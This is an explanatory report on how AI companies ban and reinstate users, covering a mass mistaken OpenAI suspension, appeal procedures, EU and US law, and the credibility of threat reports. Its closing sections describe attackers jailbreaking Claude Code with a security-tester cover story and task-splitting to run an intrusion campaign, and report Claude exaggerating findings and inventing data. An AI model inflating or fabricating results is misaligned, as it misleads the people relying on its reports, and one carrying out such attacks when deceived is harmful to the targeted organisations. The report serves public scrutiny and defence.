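On 5 June 2026 OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". The company did not give the cause or say how many accounts were affected. Outsiders can't tell whether a classifier, a faulty software update or an employee was responsible, or whether it could happen again.

The monitoring service Pingoru kept a timestamped copy of OpenAI's updates, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). It puts the start of the incident at 13:26 UTC, when OpenAI reported trouble with logins and with Codex, its coding agent. Almost two hours later, OpenAI told users that it had suspended accounts by mistake. At 16:09, it said all services had "fully recovered".

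That was premature, because at 19:09 OpenAI was still working through the effects on subscriptions and credits, and at 21:19 it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the start. By then, according to OpenAI, it had restored the wrongly suspended accounts and emailed their owners. Because OpenAI corrected the mistake without users having to win appeals, statistics based only on appeals would leave out such corrections, even when they affect many people.

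Some users were still complaining days later. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student, Kanon0917, reported a ban at 17:53 UTC on 5 June, after OpenAI had first declared the problem solved. The student had lost access to research notes and outlines for papers. OpenAI's staff moved the case to a private support ticket, so its outcome is not public. In a reply to rvarella in *Account Deactivated*, staff also asked anyone whose account had not been restored to open a ticket.

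Complaints like these can't show how common mistakes are. People whose accounts work have no reason to post, people who broke the rules may pretend they didn't, and honest users can misunderstand what happened to them. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, blamed the mass suspension for a ban and said that an early appeal was automatically refused. OpenAI's staff replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. The staff also gave the wrong month for the mass suspension, so readers have some reason to doubt both accounts.

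Staff told Madbaron that once OpenAI has issued a final decision on an appeal, support can't reverse it or start a second review. If a user appeals before the company has recognised a fault in its own systems, a reviewer who doesn't know about the fault may reject the appeal. The user then has to rely on the company to find the affected account on its own initiative.

### How a banned user appeals

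To appeal a ban, a Claude user must log in to the banned account and fill out a form, which goes to the Anthropic team that enforces the rules. Anthropic's help page gives only general reasons for bans, such as repeated violations of the usage policy. Tom's Hardware reported that Belo's only point of contact was a form. Anthropic now also lets members of a paused organisation request a review if their own accounts are in good standing.

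OpenAI sends most users an email with a link to the appeal form. According to OpenAI, those who can't open the email can find the form on its website, and those who never received one can contact support. The company asks users for account numbers, an explanation of how they used the service and, if a thief may have used the account, the dates and any unfamiliar charges. Victims of stolen credentials need a way to appeal, but Anthropic's login requirement could exclude those whose password the thief has changed, unless they can first recover the account.

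According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users in its products or by email when it confirms a violation. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's use of Google's AI products or on their whole Google account, and users can appeal. Restricting the whole account could cut someone off from their email and stored files as well as a chatbot. Developers who use Gemini through Google Cloud have a separate procedure. When MICHELA_BARRASSO asked for help on the developer forum after an appeal went unanswered, a staff member replied that only the Google Cloud team could review the suspension.

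Users often receive too little information to defend themselves. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" notify them with details and reasons. jungwuk, in *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, knew the category of the alleged violation but apparently not which message led to it. The user first suspected the instructions for a moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children. In a later post, the user instead suspected a stranger's message from a Minecraft server, which a translation tool had sent through the account. OpenAI rejected the appeal, and outsiders can't judge whether it was right. But users who have to guess what they did wrong may use their only appeal to answer the wrong accusation.

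Companies have a good reason to withhold some details about a ban: a scammer who learns which message triggered a detector can evade that detector next time. That reason rarely applies to the name of the rule or the date of the violation. It is also weak when the user probably isn't an adversary, as with a customer who has paid for years and made one odd request.

Users also commonly complain that no person reads their appeals. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl, a subscriber for more than three years, describes receiving only what looked like automated refusals after a ban in June 2026. OpenAI said in its EU report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against terminations. Both could be true, since a reviewer may send a standard reply. A short explanation that referred to something in the user's appeal would be better evidence that someone had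 read it.

Speed matters too, especially for people who use AI for work. Belo regained access after 15 hours and OpenAI's users after up to 17, but these were mass suspensions that drew complaints from many people at once. Tom's Hardware could not establish whether publicity had sped up Belo's reinstatement. An individual with no audience may wait much longer. Anthropic warns that replies are unusually slow after a recent launch, and neither its appeal page nor OpenAI's gives a deadline for decisions or a typical waiting time.

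Anthropic lets banned users export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This makes waiting less harmful, since a student with an essay due the next day could retrieve a draft and continue elsewhere, and it doesn't let a suspected scammer keep using the model. Other companies could offer exports at little risk when the data contain nothing dangerous.

A successful appeal restores the account but may not undo other harm from the ban. After the June suspensions, OpenAI said in its status updates that it was working on the effects on subscriptions and credits, but did not mention compensation for missed deadlines or lost business. If a company has already shared indicators from the account, other firms may have acted on them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises on its appeal page to tell those firms about a reversal, so a user cleared by one company could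 remain under suspicion at the others.

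## Which laws give a banned user notice, reasons and an appeal?

European Union law gives people banned by an AI company more rights than American law does, at least on paper. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires many online services to explain their bans and hear complaints. It is often unclear which of the act's rules cover chatbots, because legislators wrote it for services that carry, store or search other people's content, and finished it about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American law mostly leaves bans to the contract between the company and the user, which the company writes.

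### What the Digital Services Act requires

According to the text from the Council of the EU (2022), some of the Act's duties apply to every intermediary, while others apply only to hosting services, which store information for their users. The right to complain applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also make the information they store public. Small firms are generally exempt from handling these complaints.

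Article 14 requires every intermediary to explain in plain language how it enforces its rules, including any use of algorithms, and to enforce them in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". If an intermediary closed all 60 accounts of an honest firm because of one flagged message, the firm could argue that this was disproportionate, but Article 14 doesn't give it a procedure for doing so.

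Article 17 requires hosting services to give reasons. When a host suspends or terminates an account because the user's content was illegal or broke the terms, it must send a statement of reasons no later than the day the ban starts. The statement must include:

- the facts the company relied on, and whether it acted on someone's complaint or its own investigation
- the law or contract term that the user allegedly broke
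- any use of automated tools in the decision
- the ways to challenge it.

These details would have helped the ChatGPT user who had to guess which message led to a ban for sexual content involving children. Companies can still keep some details of their detectors secret, because the reasons they give need only be as precise as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances".

A host owes no statement of reasons to a user whose contact details it doesn't know, or when the information is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The Act's preamble gives bots and fake accounts as examples of the manipulation this covers. The fake escort service that advertised to men in Indonesia would probably fall under this exception. A government's covert propaganda may not, because it isn't obviously commercial. A hacker who uses a chatbot to write malware isn't spreading content at all. Read literally,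 the Act could therefore require a host to give an explanation to a state propagandist but not to a romance scammer. A court might avoid this odd result by relying on the preamble's broader reference to "other deceptive uses of the service".

Another limit of Article 17 could matter more to honest users. It covers only bans that a company imposes because of information the user provided. A company that bans someone for connecting from an unsupported country or failing an identity check could argue that Article 17 doesn't apply because the ban had nothing to do with content.

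Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is only likely to happen. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in the Tumbler Ridge case. If the user had lived in Germany and the article covered ChatGPT, OpenAI might well have had to report the account. Ordinary fraud and covert propaganda don't trigger the duty. The article does not require the company to tell the user about the report and, according to the preamble, provides no legal basis for profiling users to look for possible crimes.

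Under Article 20, an online platform must let users challenge a ban free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software, and the platform must give the user reasons. If the complaint shows that the ban was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute, at little or no cost, to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The decision isn't binding, so the platform can leave the ban in place. Appeals Centre Europe reports that the share of cases in which platforms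 supply the content reviewers need has stopped rising.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable time and after a warning. A warning would give a hacking group time to move to new accounts. However, the Act's preamble leaves companies free to take other measures against misuse under their own terms, so Article 23 doesn't prevent them from banning such a group immediately. Platforms must also stop processing complaints, again after a warning, from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, which could help against an operator who runs dozens of accounts and appeals every ban.

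### Does the Act cover a chatbot?

ChatGPT and Claude store users' prompts, uploaded files and past conversations, which looks like hosting. But people use them mainly to get new text from a model, so a court might consider the storage incidental. A banned user would be entitled to a statement of reasons if the services count as hosting, but perhaps not if the storage is incidental.

A private chatbot conversation is much harder to describe as an online platform, because the definitions in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) require dissemination to the public, meaning to a potentially unlimited number of people, and a chatbot normally answers one. But AI companies also offer public features, such as OpenAI's catalogue of customised GPTs. Someone banned for publishing a deceptive GPT could therefore have a right to complain under Article 20, while someone banned for writing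 the same text in a private chat might not. If the person banned for a private chat also had a public GPT, they could argue that Article 20 applies because the ban closed that too.

The companies accept that the Act covers part of what they do. Anthropic's overview for May to December 2025 doesn't list which Claude.ai features are in scope, but it describes how the company's outside search provider blocks illegal web addresses, so web search is probably one of them. The overview contains no figures for bans or complaints, which Anthropic reports in a separate template. Anthropic's worldwide totals don't show how many banned users were in Europe or which of them had rights under the Act.

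OpenAI's report for 2025 is broader, covering ChatGPT itself as well as ChatGPT Search, GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It doesn't say whether those include a ban for something the user wrote in a private chat, which is what matters most to someone accused of belonging to a malicious network.

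### ChatGPT is now a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which put it in the most heavily regulated group under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category covers search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights. The designations of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox brought the number of very large platforms and search engines to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

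ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT for conversations, which may involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a system related to search, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right.

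Designating ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't make it a host or an online platform, so the designation doesn't give banned users a right to reasons under Article 17 or to an appeal under Article 20. OpenAI will have to publish a short summary of its terms and the available remedies. If its risk assessment found that careless bans were harming users' rights, OpenAI would also have to address them, perhaps by changing how it enforces its terms. This might reduce mistakes, but an individual user couldn't rely on it to recover an account.

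Claude has no such designation. Anthropic calculated that its EU users in the six months to 31 October 2025 were well below the threshold.

### Bans by software and bans on businesses

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not a chatbot counts as a host, so it may be a more dependable source of rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

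A ban probably has a significant effect on a freelancer whose income depends on the account, but perhaps not on someone who uses a chatbot for recipes. How much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 is also disputed. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, because Uber had not shown that human involvement was more than symbolic. An AI company whose reviewers approve nearly every flag after barely looking at it could lose for the same reason.

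Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human investigator actually made the decision. A user banned by software for an odd login may therefore have a stronger right to human review than a user an investigator studied for weeks and linked to a foreign intelligence service. This makes some sense, because no human has yet reviewed the first user's case, but the second user faces a much graver allegation and may need an impartial reviewer even more.

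Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer a person who asks for their data. If software alone made a significant decision about that person, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims that this information includes trade secrets, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An AI company could probably protect the details of a detector this way, but it could hardly justify refusing to give any explanation.

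A separate 2019 EU regulation protects businesses that reach consumers through online platforms. A platform that stops serving such a business altogether must normally give reasons at least 30 days in advance. It can act sooner if the law requires it or the business has repeatedly broken the terms, so a persistent scammer may not get the 30 days' notice. A developer who sells a service to consumers inside ChatGPT might qualify, but a freelancer who uses ChatGPT to do work for clients would not.

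In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing that regulation because newer laws overlap with it, though the proposal would keep a few provisions for a transitional period. The repeal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The same package would make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions under Article 22.

### The contract usually decides in the United States

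No general American law requires a company to explain why it closed an account or to hear an appeal. A company can't refuse customers because of their race, but otherwise it has wide discretion. A banned user's most obvious claim is for breach of contract, and the terms of service usually permit the ban.

In *Section 230's Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More*, the legal scholar Goldman describes "yet another failed lawsuit over account terminations". A user named Thompson sued over a disabled social media account, and the court held that he had no property interest in it. His contract claim also failed, partly because the terms reserved the right to terminate accounts and waived damages.

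Companies can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from many lawsuits over content. Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects a service that restricts access to material it considers objectionable, but only if it acts in good faith, so Thompson's allegations of theft might have defeated this defence. Companies therefore often prefer Section 230(c)(1), which has no good-faith condition and prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of someone else's information. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, reports that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* a federal court in California held that Section 230 protected X from claims over a suspended account. The court ruled this way even though X had allegedly let an AI system choose the account, a fact that could help a user in Europe.

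It is less certain that Section 230 protects a chatbot company. The user writes the prompts, but the company doesn't publish them, so the law's protection of publishers has little to apply to. If the company bans someone over the model's output, it must also show that the output was another person's information. Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the status of AI output under Section 230 a growing battleground. Even if a banned user defeated the Section 230 defense, the contract would still allow the ban.

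Some states have tried to limit companies' discretion over what they remove and whom they ban. *Online Account Terminations/Content Removals* calls such measures "must-carry" laws, because they would make services carry users and content they would rather refuse. Texas's House Bill 20, passed in 2021, forbids social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to discriminate by viewpoint. When these platforms remove a user's post for breaking their rules, they must also explain why and allow an appeal, which they must decide within 14 working days. Florida passed a similar law that required a detailed explanation for each decision.

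In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside two appeals court rulings on these laws and sent the cases back for a fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects a platform's expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts for a feed. The Court did not decide whether a state may require explanations and appeals, but told the lower courts to consider whether such requirements unduly burden the platforms' expression.

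*Moody* offers little guidance on chatbots. An AI company that bans a suspected scammer isn't selecting posts for a feed, so a state might have more freedom to require the company to offer an appeal. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a platform that leaves its moderation to an AI model is still making an expressive choice. But House Bill 20 covers services whose primary purpose is to let users post to other users, so it wouldn't give a ChatGPT user an appeal even if the courts upheld it in full.

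### AI companies in court

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a banned user's claim against an AI company. Several rulings on related disputes suggest how a court might decide one.

Two rulings against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, concern whether users had agreed to its terms at all. In October 2026 a federal judge refused to send a subscriber's dispute to private arbitration because, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), the sign-up page had not given reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. In August a judge had refused for a similar reason to move another user's privacy suit to Texas, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reported. A banned user who had signed up through the same pages could use these rulings to stay in open court, and might also argue that the clause allowing termination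 doesn't bind them. But without a contract, the user would find it hard to show that xAI had promised to keep the account open.

Consumer law might give banned users another basis for a claim. In November 2026 a magistrate judge allowed part of a proposed class action over usage limits on Claude's most expensive plans to proceed. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* quotes the judge as finding the advertising "plausibly misleading". The case isn't about bans, but a banned subscriber might make a similar claim if a company advertised reliable access or careful human review and didn't provide it.

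A court can also require a company to keep someone out. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A California judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A potential victim may therefore sue a company that reinstates a dangerous user, whereas the company's contract protects it quite well against lawsuits from users it has banned by mistake. This gives the company a financial reason to leave doubtful bans in place.

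German courts are more willing to examine bans, although the known cases involve social media. Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) held in *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026) that a social network's terms on removing posts and blocking users were invalid because they contained no binding procedure for hearing the user. The court also treated permanent deactivation as a termination for cause, so the company had to prove it had a good reason.

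Users have also won back access through interim orders. LHR's *OLG Frankfurt* describes one requiring Meta to unblock an influencer's Instagram account and places it in an established line of rulings. LHR is a law firm that obtained one of the cited orders, so it has a reason to sound optimistic. Several of the rulings have the docket mark for competition cases. If they depended on the platform's market power, they would help users less against an AI company with strong rivals.

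Even urgent court proceedings can take months. A video platform banned a user's channel in November 2024, and he sought an interim order to restore it and two others. The higher regional court in Bamberg ruled on the appeal eight months after the ban (OLG Bamberg, 2025). It ordered the platform to pay three quarters of the costs, which suggests that the user mostly won.

### The same freelancer in Munich and Houston

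Suppose a freelance translator pays 20 euros or dollars a month for a chatbot and uses it to translate messages for a client's legitimate dating site. A detector mistakes the work for a romance scam, and the chatbot company's software closes the account without human review. The translator misses a deadline and loses a job worth 3,000 euros or dollars.

| Demand | Munich | Houston |
|---|---|---|
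| Reasons for the ban | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a host | Whatever the company's own policy offers |
| Review by a person | Probably, under Article 22 of the GDPR | Whatever the company's own policy offers |
| Independent review out of court | Only if the ban concerns an online platform, and the result isn't binding | Arbitration, if the terms provide for it |
| Copy of personal data | Yes, normally within a month | Probably not as a legal right |
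| Proof in court | The company probably has to prove a good reason for the ban | The translator has to prove that the company broke the contract or a law |
| Compensation | Possible if the company was at fault | The terms may exclude or cap it |

The translator in Munich should ask for human review and for the data the company holds about them, since neither request depends on whether the chatbot is a host. They could also complain to the German regulator, which received more than 2,000 complaints about possible violations of the Digital Services Act in 2025, according to MLex's *German regulator received 2,000 digital services law complaints in 2025*. But OpenAI and Anthropic both provide their European services through Irish companies, so the Irish regulator would usually have to handle the complaint, and it is unlikely to do so before the translator's next deadline.

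A lawsuit in Germany would be promising but uncertain for the translator. The Munich court's rule about hearing users first might not extend to a chatbot, because a chatbot ban restricts public speech much less than a ban from a social network. The rule that the company must prove its reasons would apply to a chatbot more easily, because it rests on ordinary contract law. Someone who uses an account for work generally isn't a consumer under EU rules, so the company could more easily hold the translator to a clause choosing Irish law or Irish courts. The company might also be able to end the subscription with ordinary notice, without proving misconduct.

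In Houston, the translator would have to rely mainly on the company's appeal form. The Texas privacy law lets consumers obtain their data, but it excludes people acting in a commercial context, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The translator could sue in a local justice court, which hears claims of up to $20,000. But if the terms limited damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, the translator could recover at most $240 of a $3,000 loss. Texas's deceptive trade practices law treats most small businesses as consumers, but the translator would need to show that the company had misled them, and a mistaken ban alone wouldn't prove that.

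The two translators' rights also differ after a successful appeal. Suppose the company had already told a competitor that the account belonged to a scammer. If the company corrects or erases the Munich translator's record, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to inform everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It must also tell the translator who those recipients are, if asked. The Houston translator has no comparable right and might learn that the accusation was shared only when the competitor closed their account too.

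## Who can check what companies say about the networks they remove?

Outsiders can check a company's public report about a network only if the company shares its evidence or the network left traces in public. Appeals don't help them do this, because an appeal only lets a banned user contest one decision. Social media companies have reported on covert networks for longer than AI companies have, and for several years they let researchers examine much of the evidence.

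### Judging conduct instead of content

Facebook calls the covert networks it removes "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the term in a video. Gleicher (2019) reported in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that Facebook had taken down over 50 such networks in 12 months.

Facebook's rule is about behavior. It prohibits people from working together and using fake accounts to mislead others, so a network can break the rule even if everything it posts is true. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Facebook doesn't rely on content because deceptive campaigns reuse genuine posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly share memes that the operators made. If Facebook removed everyone who had posted one of these memes, it would remove many of the people the campaign had deceived.

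This approach also spares Facebook from deciding which political opinions are acceptable. But political campaigns routinely ask supporters to post together, so the judgment depends almost entirely on whether the accounts are fake. Bruns (2024), in *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’*, summarises a talk by the media scholar Richard Rogers, who found that the definition of such behaviour had changed substantially since 2018. Counts of removed networks from different years may therefore not measure the same thing.

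Twitter (now X) was the most open company. In October 2018 it published more than 10 million posts from accounts that it had linked to Iran and to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. In the public version, Twitter disguised the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, which gave some protection to anyone it had included by mistake. In early 2019 it concluded that 228 of the 3,841 accounts it had attributed to Russia more likely belonged to a network in Venezuela. Twitter found this error itself, but because the data were public, researchers who had used them could correct their work.

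Facebook shared data mainly with partners it chose, such as the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, the analysis firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Facebook had donated to the Atlantic Council, so these partners were not entirely independent. They still published findings awkward for American institutions. In August 2022, Graphika and the Stanford group analysed accounts that Twitter and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had removed. They described a covert campaign that had promoted American interests abroad for almost five years. Meta later linked its part of the network to people associated with the US military.

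### A real protest on a fake page

On 31 July 2018 Facebook announced that it had removed eight pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior (Gleicher, 2018). One of the pages, Resisters, had created an event called "No Unite the Right 2 - DC", a protest against a white supremacist rally in Washington. Facebook also deleted the event.

By then the protest had real organisers. Five local groups had accepted Resisters' invitation to co-host the event. Mark Lance of Shut It Down DC, one of the groups involved, said activists had been planning protests since June, mostly offline (KPBS, 2018). Shut It Down DC told DCist readers that local organisers had filled the event page with their own messages, graphics and videos, and had promoted only their own views.

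Facebook's public evidence of a Russian connection was that an Internet Research Agency account had co-hosted the Resisters page for seven minutes. That is unusual for an American activist page, but it is weak evidence that Russians controlled the page and no evidence about the other groups. Facebook may well have been right about Resisters, but it made a mistake in deleting the work of people who had joined in good faith.

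As EFF pointed out at the time, Facebook gave these activists no opportunity to explain their part in the event or to dispute the claim about its founders. HuffPost reported that several of them thought the email about the removal was spam or phishing. Facebook sent at least one organiser a longer email offering to help promote a new event page. The replacement soon had more than 1,500 people attending or interested, so the lasting damage was probably small.

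Outsiders discovered the mistake quickly because the event had been public, its organisers knew one another, and they talked to reporters. After a chatbot ban, reporters could still interview the organisers but would have no page to look at.

### How outside access shrank

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company stopped releasing data on the networks it removed. In 2023 it ended free access to its programming interface, which researchers had used to collect posts. Collecting posts on a large scale then cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

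Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains more data in some respects, but researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations don't qualify. EU law requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers some data, and this requirement may eventually apply to ChatGPT's search function too.

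Critics accused the Stanford Internet Observatory of helping the government censor Americans, and in 2023 it faced lawsuits and congressional demands for documents. Its founding director stepped down that November, and in 2024 Stanford did not renew its research manager's contract. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory under outside pressure. It said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety and other online harms would continue.

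AI companies began publishing their own reports just as outside researchers' capacity to check them was shrinking. AI-written influence campaigns usually end up on social media, so a researcher who can't search X or Facebook can't check much of what OpenAI writes about them.

### What AI companies disclose and omit

The table compares three reports: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese campaigns against American technology policy, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on seven kinds of misuse.

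| What a reader might want | Espionage report, November 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | Not given | Not given | Given in some cases |
| Indicators | None | Hashtags and screenshots of posts, but no list | Domains, addresses and app names in some cases |
| Evidence for attribution | Little beyond the choice of targets and the attackers' professionalism | Language, VPN use, work reports | Varies from case to case |
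| Date of detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not given | Usually only the period of activity |
| Number of investigations that found no violation | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The last row may matter most for judging mistakes. All three reports describe suspicions that the company considers confirmed, so readers can't learn how often similar suspicions turned out to be wrong.

Outsiders can check what reached the public. Anyone with access to X could search for hashtags from the campaign against data centres, such as #capacityauction, and see whether the posts existed and how many people responded. OpenAI placed the campaign in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far an influence operation has spread. That category is for activity that stays on one platform and finds no wider audience. A researcher could test that rating without OpenAI's help.

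Claims about who was responsible are harder to check. OpenAI judged that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that served provincial governments. It apparently based this on work reports they had uploaded to ChatGPT, which only OpenAI can read. Public evidence can also disappear. X seems to have suspended all the accounts that spread the false story of a ChatGPT data leak, and to have done so independently of OpenAI's findings. This supports OpenAI's judgement that the accounts were fake, but leaves outsiders with little to examine except OpenAI's screenshots.

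Publishing the conversations would settle many of these questions, but it would do considerable harm to privacy. Twitter could disguise account names and release the posts, which were already public. But a chatbot user may reveal their own or someone else's identity in any sentence, as the romance scammers did when they pasted in messages from their victims.

Anthropic's September report contains an even harder case. It accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic could therefore read the work of people who had never chosen to use Claude. Its report describes some of that work, including an engineer's internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company and a Russian IT operator's database with live credentials, but leaves out their names. A fuller account would have been better evidence against Moonshot and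 DeepSeek, but it would have violated these people's privacy a second time.

The omissions sometimes protect people from unfair accusations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries or biological agents in the five biology cases. This was the right choice because Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, but it also means independent biologists can't judge whether the company understood the scientists' work.

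### The espionage report of November 2025

The best-known dispute over a threat report concerns an attack that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to the company, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and notified affected organisations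 "as appropriate".

The most quoted claim was that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the speed, volume and pattern of activity but did not say what unit of work it counted, so nobody could reproduce the figure from the report. In one of the report's two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was about 1% to 14%, mostly below the 10–20% that Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign. Other stages may have needed more human work, or Anthropic may have counted something other than time.

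Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first described thousands of requests per second and now describes thousands of requests, often several per second. No person types that fast, so software was clearly sending the requests. But ordinary hacking scripts also work at that speed, so the rate alone can't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

Security researchers' main complaint was that Anthropic's report lacked indicators. Kevin Beaumont told CyberScoop readers that it had none, described off-the-shelf techniques and left too little room for outside validation. One consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's site, says that without indicators, defenders couldn't find out whether they had been victims too. It contrasts the report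 with an advisory on Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners, which listed detailed indicators.

Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. His request addresses a different problem from Beaumont's. A bank could use a list of addresses and dates to search its own records for the attackers, but not to find out whether Claude or a person had chosen each step. That would require the conversations, which would probably also reveal the victims' weaknesses and passwords. A trusted outsider could examine the conversations in confidence, but Anthropic did not report such a review.

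Anthropic had already addressed part of the criticism in its original report. It had told authorities, industry partners and affected organisations about the attack, so some defenders received more information than the public did. It had also conceded that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic and Beaumont largely agreed about the tools, but Anthropic thought the important news was how much labour the AI had replaced, while Beaumont was looking for techniques that defenders had not seen before.

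Anthropic's report included some unflattering admissions that a company writing pure publicity might have left out. The attackers had tricked Claude with a cover story, and the company noticed the attack only after it had gone on for some time. Claude had also exaggerated its findings and invented some data, including passwords that did not work.

Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the 2025 claim that an AI model can do most of the work of an intrusion. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was now using AI in this way, and that publicly available software reproduced much of the method. Two of the attackers, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, used groups of AI agents against about 50 organisations.

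The same evidence weakens one reason for blaming a state. In 2025 Anthropic called the operation "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", and wrote that the attackers had reached a scale typical of state campaigns. By 2026 it warned that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. The models had improved in between, so two students might not have managed the earlier campaign, but the attribution to the Chinese state now depends more on evidence that Anthropic has not published. The later cases also can't confirm the 30 targets or the 80–90% figure.

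Anthropic has changed its practice, possibly because of the criticism. Its September 2026 report gives indicators for several operations, including domains, a network address and app names from the dating-app scheme. The company sent other indicators privately to Apple and Google, the app store operators the scheme had deceived.

### Reports that serve their authors

Some critics of the espionage report questioned Anthropic's motives as well as its evidence. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour established companies, and of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released open models. Readers can't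 tell from these interests who was right about the attack.

A threat report can also advertise the product it describes. Anthropic's 2025 report ends by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence, and it urges security teams to experiment with AI. This may be good advice, but Anthropic sells AI and so has a commercial interest in giving it.

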